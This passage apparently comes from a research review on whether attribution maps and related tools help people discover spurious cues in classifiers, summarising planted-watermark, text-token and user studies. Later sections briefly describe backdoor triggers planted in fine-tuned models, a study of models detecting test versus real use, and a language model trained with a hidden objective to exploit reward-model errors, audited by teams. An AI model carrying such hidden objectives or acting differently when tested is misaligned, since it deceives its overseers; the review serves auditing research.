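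Hinns and Martens trained networks with watermarks on different shares of the zebra photographs and ranked 12 image segments by their attribution under a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. As the share rose, the watermark's rank improved at first, which suggests that training affected the attribution. From a share of 25% upwards, the rank moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, where 1 is the top rank. Over the same range, the accuracy lost when the watermark was misleading or missing grew from 3.6% to 50%. Someone could have noticed a weak shortcut from the map, but the map would have looked much the same for a network that relied only on the watermark.

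In other results, attribution does follow reliance. In Birchfield's experiment, the brightest point of the map never fell on the white square if the network had trained without it, although the square was easy to see. Birchfield used the input gradient and Grad-CAM. Neither method multiplies the scores by pixel values, and Clark and colleagues did not test either one. *Hide and Seek* (2026) reports that attribution to real concepts fell as classifiers came to rely more on an injected shortcut. Across 11 levels of the shortcut, the correlation was 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. But that comparison needs a series of models, and an engineer could not tell from low scores for the real concepts what had replaced them.

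Clark and colleagues showed that several widely used attribution methods can strongly highlight a watermark in a network that has learned to ignore it or cancel it out. They tested only one simple type of network in each experiment, with default settings for the methods, so their results don't show that prominence drives every attribution map.

### Rereading past successes

In the best-known success of this kind, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used layer-wise relevance propagation to examine a classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues chose the same settings for the method and obtained bright watermarks from networks of every kind. A bright patch on the map is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on a watermark without a test that adds or removes the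 watermark, though this doesn't mean that the horse classifier ignored its own.

A highlighted watermark can still be a useful lead if it prompts that test, but an edge filter would have produced the same lead, and looking through the photographs might have too. Attribution would add more if it could distinguish a faint cue the model relies on from brighter structures it ignores. Zhou and colleagues found that no method marked faint cues reliably.

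The same doubt applies to maps that highlight the right feature. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue in scans, as cancerous cells do in microscope images. A doctor who sees them marked on a map may conclude that the model has learned the disease, when the method is mostly responding to contrast. Tests that plant a bright tag and measure the attribution on it can overstate how well a method works for the same reason. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into the background.

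## Planted and discovered cues in text classifiers

Discovering a cue seems easier in text than in images, because anyone can read a highlighted word. Words are also separate units, so an auditor can rank them by attribution score and check the highest first. This helps only if the cue ranks near the top and the auditor recognises it as spurious.

### Articles in beer reviews

Alongside their image tests, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Nothing else predicted the label, so the classifier's accuracy of over 97% had to come from the articles.

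The classifier used attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight. Many researchers read these weights as attribution scores. The network computes a vector $h_i$ for each word and combines the vectors into one for the whole review:

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1$$

Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than they would have received with random weights. Their average share of the attention over 11 training runs was 10.3%.

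The weights may still accurately record how the network combined its vectors. Each $h_i$ also contains information about the surrounding words, so the vector for "beer" could carry information about a nearby "the". But an auditor who saw "beer" highlighted would look for the problem in the wrong place.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. In the other half, the articles were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. When the predictive articles were in the first half, they received an average of 15.9% of the attention while making up 4.1% of the words, but the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 percentage points. In the first run, the attention went only to the predictive articles, so anyone who looked at that run alone would have concluded that attention reveals the cue. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they received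 12.0% of the attention, and the random ones received about as much.

Rationale models, in which a selector picks out some of the words and a classifier sees only those, did better. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions to select between 7% and 15% of the words. Both picked out the articles almost perfectly, except that at the lowest selection rate one version tended to choose the first few words of the review. When only half of the articles were predictive, the models still selected almost only articles, but they included some useless ones and missed some predictive ones. An auditor would have learned that articles mattered, but not which ones. As with Attri-Net, she would also have had to replace the model she wanted to audit.

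With the labelled reviews, the investigator could have found the original cue by counting words. "The" appeared only in positive reviews and "a" only in negative ones, so both would top a list of words ranked by how well they predict the label. Counting can't show that the model uses a word, but the investigator could test that by swapping the two words and running the model again.

### Rankings when the scorer knows the cue

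In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested gradients, Integrated Gradients and LIME, which are alternatives to attention for scoring words. They applied these methods to BERT classifiers and to LSTMs, an older recurrent design. The datasets were short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each dataset they added examples containing invented tokens (words or parts of words) such as "#0" and "#1".

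The planted cues were of three types. In the single-token type, the label depended on whether "#0" or "#1" was present. In the token-in-context type, "#0" or "#1" determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the ordered-pair type, both tokens were present and the label depended on which came first. Models trained on data with the planted cues scored at least 99.7% on test sets where every example had the cue, while models trained on the original data scored 50%.

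If the cue has $k$ tokens, precision is the average share of them among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$\mathrm{p@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{cue}(x)|}{k}$$

A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, so the gradient has many values per token, which the user must reduce to one score. The user can average them, which lets positive and negative values cancel out, or take the length of the gradient vector, $\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets, using one of the better settings for Integrated Gradients and LIME.

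| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient average | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
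| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect at finding the cue tokens for BERT, although some researchers had considered it unsuitable because it gives only positive scores. For the LSTM, it often found only one token of a two-token cue. On toxicity comments with a token-in-context cue, a reader would have had to check the top 26 tokens on average to find both cue tokens for the LSTM, compared with the top 2 for BERT.

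Small choices, such as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, had large effects. On long film reviews with a single-token cue, the method ranked the cue first in 99% of BERT's examples when the baseline was BERT's mask token, but in only 28% when it was the padding token. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may be noise, but a gap this large probably isn't.

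Bastings and colleagues knew the cue throughout. They looked at the top one or two tokens because they knew how many tokens the cue contained, and their procedure starts with choosing the type of cue the method should find. An auditor looking for an unknown cue can do neither, and the cue would rarely be as conspicuous as "#0", which looks out of place in any film review.

### What an auditor would have to notice

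Suppose the cue is "the" and the method ranks it first. An auditor reading one review could mistake this for noise. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) found that over a third of stop words, such as "the" and "of", had SHAP scores outside the range from −0.05 to 0.05 in a sentiment classifier. To recognize the cue, the auditor would therefore have to notice that "the" was highlighted in review after review, and more strongly than other common words.

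A rule that people infer from the attribution scores in a single sentence may not hold across the data. In one sentence, the word "memorable" scored 0.48, which might lead a reader to expect more positive words to score at least as high. Only 3.1% of such words in the test data did. Rules drawn from ten sentences were more stable but still mostly unreliable.

By studying the scores systematically, the same researchers did find an unexpected tendency for stop words to have positive scores. This is apparently because SHAP hides words, and the classifier rates the resulting ungrammatical sentences more negatively. The classifier does behave this way, but it may matter little in ordinary use, where most sentences keep their stop words.

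Cues that combine tokens are harder to find. With a token in context, "#0" affects the prediction only when another token is also present. An auditor who saw "#0" highlighted might test it by inserting it into other reviews, where the prediction would usually stay the same because the other token was missing, and she might dismiss a real cue. With an ordered pair, both tokens appear equally often in both classes, so counting single words doesn't reveal the cue. She could count ordered pairs instead, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 100 million of them. Attribution could help a lot here by narrowing the search to the few words that keep appearing near the top of its rankings, though she would still have to work out that their order matters.

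### Ranking words across a dataset

Averaging each word's score over many texts can automate part of the search for spurious cues. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT's attention weights in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. In short film reviews, human annotators judged only 2% of the 50 highest-ranked words to be spurious. Most were legitimate, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt".

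Wang and colleagues then looked for words that mattered much more in one dataset than in another, since "good" should matter everywhere but "Spielberg" only for films. Finally, they replaced the remaining candidates with synonyms and kept those whose replacement changed the model's accuracy most. These steps raised the share of spurious words to 32% for film reviews and from 78% to 100% for reviews of kitchen products, where brand names were prominent. Integrated Gradients worked about as well as attention in this procedure.

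The annotators judged whether a word determined the sentiment, not how much the models relied on it. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models without the spurious words, accuracy on other datasets rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, so the models may have relied on those words only slightly. The comparison between datasets also misses any cue that both contain.

Their most convincing case used biographies of surgeons and physicians, from which earlier researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians. Six of the ten highest-ranked words were gendered, including "ms.", "she" and "he". Someone who had never thought about gender in this dataset would probably have noticed the problem from that list.

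*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) used attribution to find cues that the researchers say nobody had reported. They collected the most important tokens from tweets that a hate speech classifier had misclassified, excluding words on a list of hateful terms. The remaining tokens included "@", "&", "you", "the" and punctuation marks. Masking "the" changed 12.7% of the predictions on tweets that contained it, and masking "@" changed 10.5%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This is good evidence of discovery because the ranking suggested the cues and a separate test confirmed them. Statistics computed from the labels alone also identified some of the same tokens.

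Pezeshkpour and colleagues also combined attribution with influential training examples by highlighting the words that made each example influential. This can reveal a cue that is absent from the text under inspection. In a small study, nine graduate students knew that the planted cues were words but not which words. They identified the words with 47.0% accuracy using the combined method, 31.6% using Integrated Gradients, and 3.7% using influential examples alone. Bastings and colleagues criticise the averaging that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used to get one score per token, so Integrated Gradients might have done better with other settings.

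### Searching for cues without attribution

Words are also easy for a language model to read and edit, and *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to automate the search for spurious cues. Its main test was on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require. It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any example, such as whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". The system removes duplicates, repairs faulty code, and keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.

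The system then tests whether the classifier relies on each pattern. It starts with examples where the cue and the label disagree. If negation is associated with contradiction, it takes pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, and measures how often the classifier wrongly answers "contradiction":

$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b(x) = 1,\; y \neq y_k)$$

Here $b(x) = 1$ means that the pattern is present, $y_k$ is the label associated with the pattern, $y$ is the correct label, and $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's answer. A significantly higher rate when the pattern is present than when it is absent suggests that the classifier relies on the pattern. All ten patterns passed this test for both classifiers, BERT and a similar model called RoBERTa.

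But the examples with the pattern might also differ in other ways, so a language model rewrites some of them to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The effect is the average change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x)$$

Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Patterns based on words shared between the two sentences had the largest effects, and removing them lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

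The pattern that failed for both classifiers had the strongest association with its label. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. The general claim is true, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Its average effect was −7.4 points, larger than for two of the patterns that passed for BERT. It occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to detect the effect reliably.

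On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, all ten selected patterns passed the editing test for both classifiers. Six of them mentioned groups defined by race, religion or sexual orientation, and the system found these without using the dataset's own labels for such groups. By comparison, the ten single words most associated with toxicity were all insults. Derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, but a toxicity classifier arguably should respond to those. The editing test shows that a classifier relies on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious.

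The system found no pattern that the sentiment classifiers relied on. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct because the candidates were words like "excellent" and "worst", which express the sentiment itself. But the result doesn't rule out spurious cues. Wang and colleagues' annotators had accepted words such as "sitcom" and "recycled" as spurious in one of the same datasets, and the language model may not have proposed the right patterns.

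The MNLI results are also a limited test of discovery. Research from 2018 and 2019 had already shown that classifiers trained on this dataset rely on negation and on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, and the language model that proposed these patterns may have been trained on text that describes them. Planting an unfamiliar cue would be a better test.

The system does not use attribution. One of the confirmed patterns was that the second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first, which no highlighted word could show. But the system can find only patterns that code can check, which excludes many differences of topic or style. Attribution might help by suggesting words for the language model to consider. Ravuru and Srivastava did not compare their search with one based on attribution, so it is unclear which would find more.

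*Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs* (2026) describes a similar two-step audit for language models that read the output of other software. The audit uses word and character statistics to find patterns that predict the label, then removes those patterns to see whether performance drops. It also requires no attribution scores.

### Attribution in generative language models

Some recent studies apply attribution to models that generate text. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted one actor's name in positive film reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify the reviews. When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the name associated with the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points.

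By tracing the computation, they found that a few of the network's attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, responded to the names and pushed the answer towards a label. They turned this into an attribution method that scores token $i$ as

$$\sum_{h} A_{h,i}\, \mathrm{LD}_h(i)$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the token and $\mathrm{LD}_h(i)$ measures how far the information it takes from there favours one label. This method and LIME separated the planted names from random names better than Integrated Gradients did. But the researchers compared scores only at the position of the name, which they knew.

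*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) comes closer to an open search. It applies Integrated Gradients to 300 prompts to find which tokens make Microsoft's Phi-3 models classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. The researchers did not list tokens in advance, but they built the prompts around two kinds of trigger they already suspected, artificial inputs and task formatting. Nobody planted the triggers, so there is no way to count how many the method missed.

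Text has another advantage over images, which is that an auditor can check every token in a model's finite vocabulary. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses this to look for a trigger planted during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. For each token, the method measures how much fine-tuning changed what the network computes when that token is the input. This removes one of the main obstacles to discovery, the need to find a text that contains the trigger.

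The method recovers a trigger only after comparing each token's score with its scores in a set of clean fine-tuned models, so an auditor needs the original model and several fine-tuned versions that have not learned the same cue. The method also scores tokens one at a time, so it might identify both tokens of an ordered pair without showing that their order determines the answer.

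## Experiments with people who are not told the cue

Even if a map marks a cue, somebody still has to notice the mark and recognise it as a fault. In most of the experiments so far, only the researchers who had planted the cue looked at the maps. The graduate students who searched for marker words in the study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues were closer to an engineer's situation, but they knew the cue was a word. The 2022 paper by Adebayo and colleagues includes a larger study in which some participants had no hint.

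### Ratings of clean and contaminated models

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to assess models that classify dogs by breed. The participants included 30 machine learning researchers, 21 practitioners, and 52 people with no familiarity with machine learning. Adebayo and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two groups and warned only one that the models might rely on spurious cues.

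Participants saw a model's predictions together with SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores or influential training examples. A control condition showed the predictions alone. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Clean model, blinded | Clean model, warned | Contaminated model, blinded | Contaminated model, warned |
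|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Asterisks mark results that the paper reports as statistically significant. Some of these results have the same median as the control, so the ratings must have differed in ways the median does not show.

Without an explanation, blinded participants rated the contaminated model 4, the same as the clean one. With any of the three explanations, they rated it 3. Among the warned participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rated it as low as 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know the cue, and that only TCAV is effective for people who do, provided the cue is visible.

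The result for TCAV says the least about discovery, because somebody has to think of a cue before TCAV can test for it.

### Lower trust or better judgement?

The same medians can be read more favourably. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of attribution maps for images and counts this one among those in which maps helped people detect a bias. Blinded participants with SmoothGrad maps trusted the contaminated model less than those without them, and they still gave the clean model a median rating of 4.

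How useful this is depends on what happens after the rating. If an engineer's opinion of the knee model drops from "probably deploy" to "not sure", and she then runs more tests, the map has been useful. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't give the hospital an answer if it needs a yes or a no.

A lower rating for the contaminated model doesn't by itself show that an explanation helped people tell the two models apart. Influential examples lowered the blinded participants' rating of the clean model to 3 as well, so they made people more doubtful of both.

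Comparing the ratings of the clean and contaminated models under the same explanation is therefore more informative. With both SmoothGrad and TCAV, the clean model's median was one point higher whether or not the researchers had warned the participants, so on this measure the blinded participants did no worse than the warned ones. The TCAV medians for the clean and contaminated models were 4 and 3 without the warning, and 3 and 2 with it. The warning may therefore have made people stricter with every model instead of better at spotting the faulty one.

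That comparison is only suggestive, because medians on a five-point scale are very coarse. A better measure would be the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the clean model, $R_0$, exceeds a randomly chosen rating of the contaminated one, $R_1$, with ties counting as half:

$$A = P(R_0 > R_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(R_0 = R_1)$$

A value of 0.5 would mean that the ratings carry no information about which model is which. Suppose 25 people rate each model. If 13 give the clean model a 4 and 12 give it a 3, and these counts are reversed for the contaminated model, the medians are 4 and 3 but $A$ is only 0.52. If everybody gives the clean model a 4 and the contaminated model a 3, the medians are still 4 and 3 but $A$ is 1. The paper's significance tests also don't show how well the ratings distinguish the two models, since they compare the explanations with each other and with the control for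 one model at a time.

Oddly, warned participants in the control condition, who saw only predictions, preferred the contaminated model, with a median of 4 against 3. This could be chance, or the contaminated model's predictions could have looked better, which would happen if the images contained the cue. The paper doesn't specify whether the images contained it, although this matters a great deal for discovering the cue.

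Finally, we can't tell from a rating whether the participant found the cue. A participant might choose 3 because SmoothGrad maps look noisy, or because the highlighting fell on a dog's ear instead of its face. Participants gave reasons for their ratings, but Adebayo and colleagues report only the ratings, so the number of blinded participants who identified the cue is unknown.

### Dogs on matching backgrounds

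The group's earlier user study, from 2020, used a much larger cue and does report reasons. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the background of every training photograph with a scene assigned to the dog's breed, such as a canyon for beagles, a highway for pugs and snow for Great Pyrenees. They then trained a network on the ten breeds. The test photographs had the same backgrounds.

The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Each played a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each model, they saw photographs of four breeds at a time, with the predictions and attribution maps, and rated on the same kind of five-point scale whether the model was ready for customers. The question didn't mention backgrounds.

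| Method | Clean model, median | Clean model, mean | Contaminated model, median | Contaminated model, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 4 | 3.88 | 2 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3.77 | 2 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 2.81 | 3 | 3.05 |

Participants clearly preferred the clean model with the input gradient and SmoothGrad, but not with Integrated Gradients, where the contaminated model's mean was slightly higher. An auditor using Integrated Gradients could not have told from these maps which model to trust.

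Participants could pick a reason from four prepared answers or write their own. For every method, a majority said the contaminated model's map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the model.

Participants were much firmer in rejecting a network trained on random labels, one whose last layer the researchers had reset, and a sound network tested on breeds it had never seen. They rejected these mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Anyone who knows dogs can see without an attribution map that a pug labelled "beagle" is a mistake. The contaminated model presumably made few such mistakes, since each test photograph had the background that the network had learned to associate with the breed. The engineer with the knee X-rays likewise can't rely on wrong predictions to reveal the fault.

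Adebayo and colleagues caution that people without expertise in the task may rely less on the predictions. Such people would also have less idea of where the map should be bright.

The study had no group that judged the models without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed. Müller cites both studies as evidence that people who see maps become less likely to recommend a biased model, but only the 2022 study made that comparison.

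Participants were also harsher on the contaminated model in 2020 than in 2022, with a SmoothGrad median of 2 instead of 3. Several differences may explain this. When the cue is the whole background, anyone who expects the dog to be highlighted can see that the map is wrong, but a small tag or a blur is harder to notice. More of the 2020 participants had experience with machine learning. They also judged several models in one session, so they could compare the contaminated model's maps with the clean one's, which an engineer with a single model can't do.

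### Looking for biases in synthetic animals

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people directly what a model relied on. They decided against deployment ratings because participants in their pilot studies had judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. If participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues did the same, some who rated the contaminated model 3 or 4 may have found the cue and not minded it.

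Their images show two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. One pair of legs points inward on a Peeky and outward on a Stretchy. In a narrow range between the two, the animal can't be identified by its legs. The researchers made Stretchies in this range more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that colour would help identify them. Among animals that can be identified by their legs, they made the blocks of Peekies mostly cubic and those of Stretchies mostly round. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the label.

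The researchers changed one attribute at a time and measured the effect on the trained network's score to find out what it had learned. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the predictions, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for the shape of the blocks and 2.6% for the background. Background changes pushed the score in random directions. A straight-line fit explained less than 1% of the variation in the score's response to the background, compared with 75% for colour and 31% for shape.

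The researchers compared three ways of presenting the model. The simplest used only the model's inputs and outputs. It was a grid of 50 images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy.

The second consisted of counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered to change the model's answer. The network is invertible, so any list of features $z = \varphi(x)$ can be turned back into an image. Its score is $f(x) = w^\top z + b$. Moving the features a distance $\alpha$ along $w$ gives the image

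$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

whose score is higher by exactly $\alpha w^\top w$. A row of such images shows an animal turning gradually from a Peeky into a Stretchy, as the network distinguishes them.

The third was a set of automatically discovered concepts, each of which appeared as a row of example images with the relevant region highlighted.

The researchers first tried the grid on 50 people to check that the task was hard enough. They then recruited 240 more people, all with an academic degree, and assigned each to one of the three presentations. Participants watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests, and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. The researchers excluded people whose written answers showed serious misunderstandings or contained copied text, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would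 score 50%.

| Attribute | Does the model rely on it? | Image grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | No | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | No | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, but they helped people find the colour bias, which most resembles a hidden cue. With the grid, 21 of 43 people found it in the first study and 42 of 71 in the second, only 55% across both studies.

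The grid scored high for block shape because most of the obvious Peekies were cubic and most of the obvious Stretchies were round. Far more people noticed shape than colour, even though the network relied on shape less. A network that ignored shape completely would have sorted the images into almost the same columns. The grid shows which features correlate with the prediction, but participants had no way to check whether the network used them.

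Counterfactuals caused false alarms instead. The background changed slightly along the rows, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the animal's colour changed by 0.440. Twenty-one participants mentioned the background change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. They treated a visible difference as evidence that the model relied on it, which is similar to the problem with highlighted watermarks.

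The written answers also help explain why people missed the colour. Many expected a relevant attribute to fit every image, so they ruled colour out when they saw both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies, although the network used it as a partial clue. Those who thought in terms of probabilities did better. Real spurious cues are often partial too. An inspector might dismiss a hospital tag that appears on 60% of the arthritic knees and 20% of the healthy ones, for example, because there would be many exceptions.

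Participants who saw the concepts in Sixt and colleagues' study did worse than if they had guessed. The concepts highlighted regions of each image, but colour, shape and leg position all occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted animal could indicate any of them. One participant reasoned that if the legs mattered, only the legs and spine should be highlighted, but at least the whole animal was highlighted in every image. Sixt and colleagues did not test attribution maps, but these also highlight regions and would have the same difficulty.

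The researchers named the five attributes and asked about each in turn, so participants never had to come up with "colour" themselves. In this important respect, the task was easier than open discovery, where the engineer has no such list.

### When maps help people find a bias

Müller's review finds that the evidence for attribution maps is most consistent in tasks where people look for a bias or a bug. Some of the studies behind this conclusion asked participants to predict the model's behaviour on new images, which is a better test than asking for a rating. For example, a person who has worked out that a model recognises wolves by the snow can predict that it will call a husky in the snow a wolf.

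*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind with a biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants first studied images with the model's predictions, and some also saw explanations. To check whether any explanation would make people pay more attention, another group saw uninformative ones, and this group became worse at predicting the model. An auditor whose attribution method responds mostly to bright edges may therefore be worse off than one who has only the predictions.

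The same researchers tested leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape, so that participants would have to learn from the highlighted veins and edges. Müller reports that maps helped in both tasks, but not in a third, where the model kept confusing two similar species of fox and the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. If the cause-for-concern problem is real, and a contaminated model's maps of tag-free X-rays look normal, the maps would be as unhelpful to the engineer as they were to participants in the fox task.

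Other findings in the review weaken the case that attribution maps reveal unknown cues. The maps helped people establish that a model relied on an artefact, but were less useful for establishing that it didn't. Counting only how often people report a bias doesn't show whether the maps improved their judgement or made them suspicious of everything. In the study that introduced TCAV, participants using attribution maps could not always tell whether a model had used the content of a picture or a caption printed on it, even though the caption was in plain view.

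Interviews with professional developers were more positive. The developers described using maps to form and test hypotheses about what a model had learned. But Müller also reports that they tended to stop searching after a few examples seemed to reveal a problem. Developers who found one spurious cue could easily miss a second.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical experts know better than most machine-learning engineers which parts of an image a model should rely on, so they ought to be better at recognising a misplaced highlight. But in the studies of medical experts that Müller discusses, the maps were meant to help the experts read images, and they usually didn't improve the experts' accuracy.

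A randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA*, included deliberately biased AI models. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

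According to Healthcare Dive, a standard model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with explanations. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, and the clinicians were still about nine points less accurate than with no AI.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. The explanations showed this fault, but the clinicians mostly didn't act on it.

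This experiment was a realistic test of whether doctors will notice a spurious cue in the course of their work. It didn't test auditing, because the clinicians' job was to diagnose patients, and someone looking for a fault would probably study the maps more carefully. It also shows that a printed tag is much easier to recognise than a natural cue. Bone is a normal part of a chest X-ray, and age matters for many diseases, so a highlight on an old patient's bones doesn't look absurd.

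*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that when people set out to find faults, automatic tools can pick out cases where a model behaves unusually, but the behaviour may be clinically valid and simply rare. A domain expert often has to inspect the cases and decide whether the behaviour is a fault. The trial gives some reason to doubt that experts will always decide correctly, at least when they are busy with something else.

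### Teams that search for a hidden objective

The experiment closest to open discovery used a language model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic scorers that developers use to train chatbots. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective. Their tools included prompts designed to draw out the hidden behaviour, searches through the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. None of these is an attribution method in the sense of scoring the parts of an input. The fourth team could prompt the model but had no access to its weights or training data, and did not find the objective. With four teams, it is hard to separate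 the value of a tool from the skill of the people who used it, but access clearly mattered. An engineer who receives a finished network from a hospital has the weights but may not have the training data.

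## Cues missing from the images being inspected

An engineer without the training data can compute attribution maps only for the images she has. Each map describes a single image, so if none of her X-rays contains the hospital tag, no map can highlight it, however accurate the method is. Maps of images without the cue can still show signs of contamination, such as the bright empty corners in Birchfield's Grad-CAM maps, but she can't tell from these signs what the missing cue looks like.

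### How many maps it takes

If a share $q$ of the images contains the cue and the engineer picks $n$ of them at random, the probability that at least one contains it is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 20% of the X-rays carry a tag, an investigator who inspects attribution maps for 14 randomly chosen X-rays has just over a 95% chance of including at least one with the tag. If a cue appears in only 1 of every 3,000 images, inspecting 100 maps gives her about a 3% chance of including an image with the cue, and she would need to inspect about 9,000 to reach 95%.

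If a rare cue appears in a fraction $q$ of images, an investigator needs to inspect roughly $3/q$ random images to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By the same rule, if she inspects 100 random X-rays and finds none with the cue, she can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the X-rays have it. In an archive of 50,000, that could still be almost 1,500 X-rays.

These figures hold only if one image containing the cue is enough to reveal it. If the map marks the cue only half the time, and the investigator recognises only half of those marks as a fault, the share of images that reveal the cue falls from $q$ to $q/4$. She would then need 59 maps instead of 14 for the common tag, and about 36,000 for the rare cue.

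Sorting the images by predicted class helps if the investigator already suspects a class. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally common classes, and a cue found in 1 of every 3,000 images always makes it predict the same class. About a quarter of the images assigned to that class contain the cue, so attribution maps for 11 of them would very likely include one with the cue. But if she doesn't know which class to check, she would need 11 maps for each of the 1,000 classes, or 11,000 in total, which is more than she would need with random selection.

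*Auditing Visualizations* shows how much attribution methods depend on having images that contain the cue. When Denain and Steinhardt gave four attribution methods images with a backdoor trigger, the maps distinguished these from ordinary images almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.94 to 1.00. Visualisations of features inside the network mostly failed this test. When given 50 ordinary photographs instead, the same four attribution methods identified only one to four of the six backdoored networks as unusual.

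In one clear exception, Integrated Gradients identified all four networks trained on photographs with the class number printed in a corner, even though the 50 test photographs had no numbers. A cue absent from the test photographs can therefore make a network's maps look unusual, at least compared with those of the 12 normal networks Denain and Steinhardt used.

### Attribution with the trigger in view

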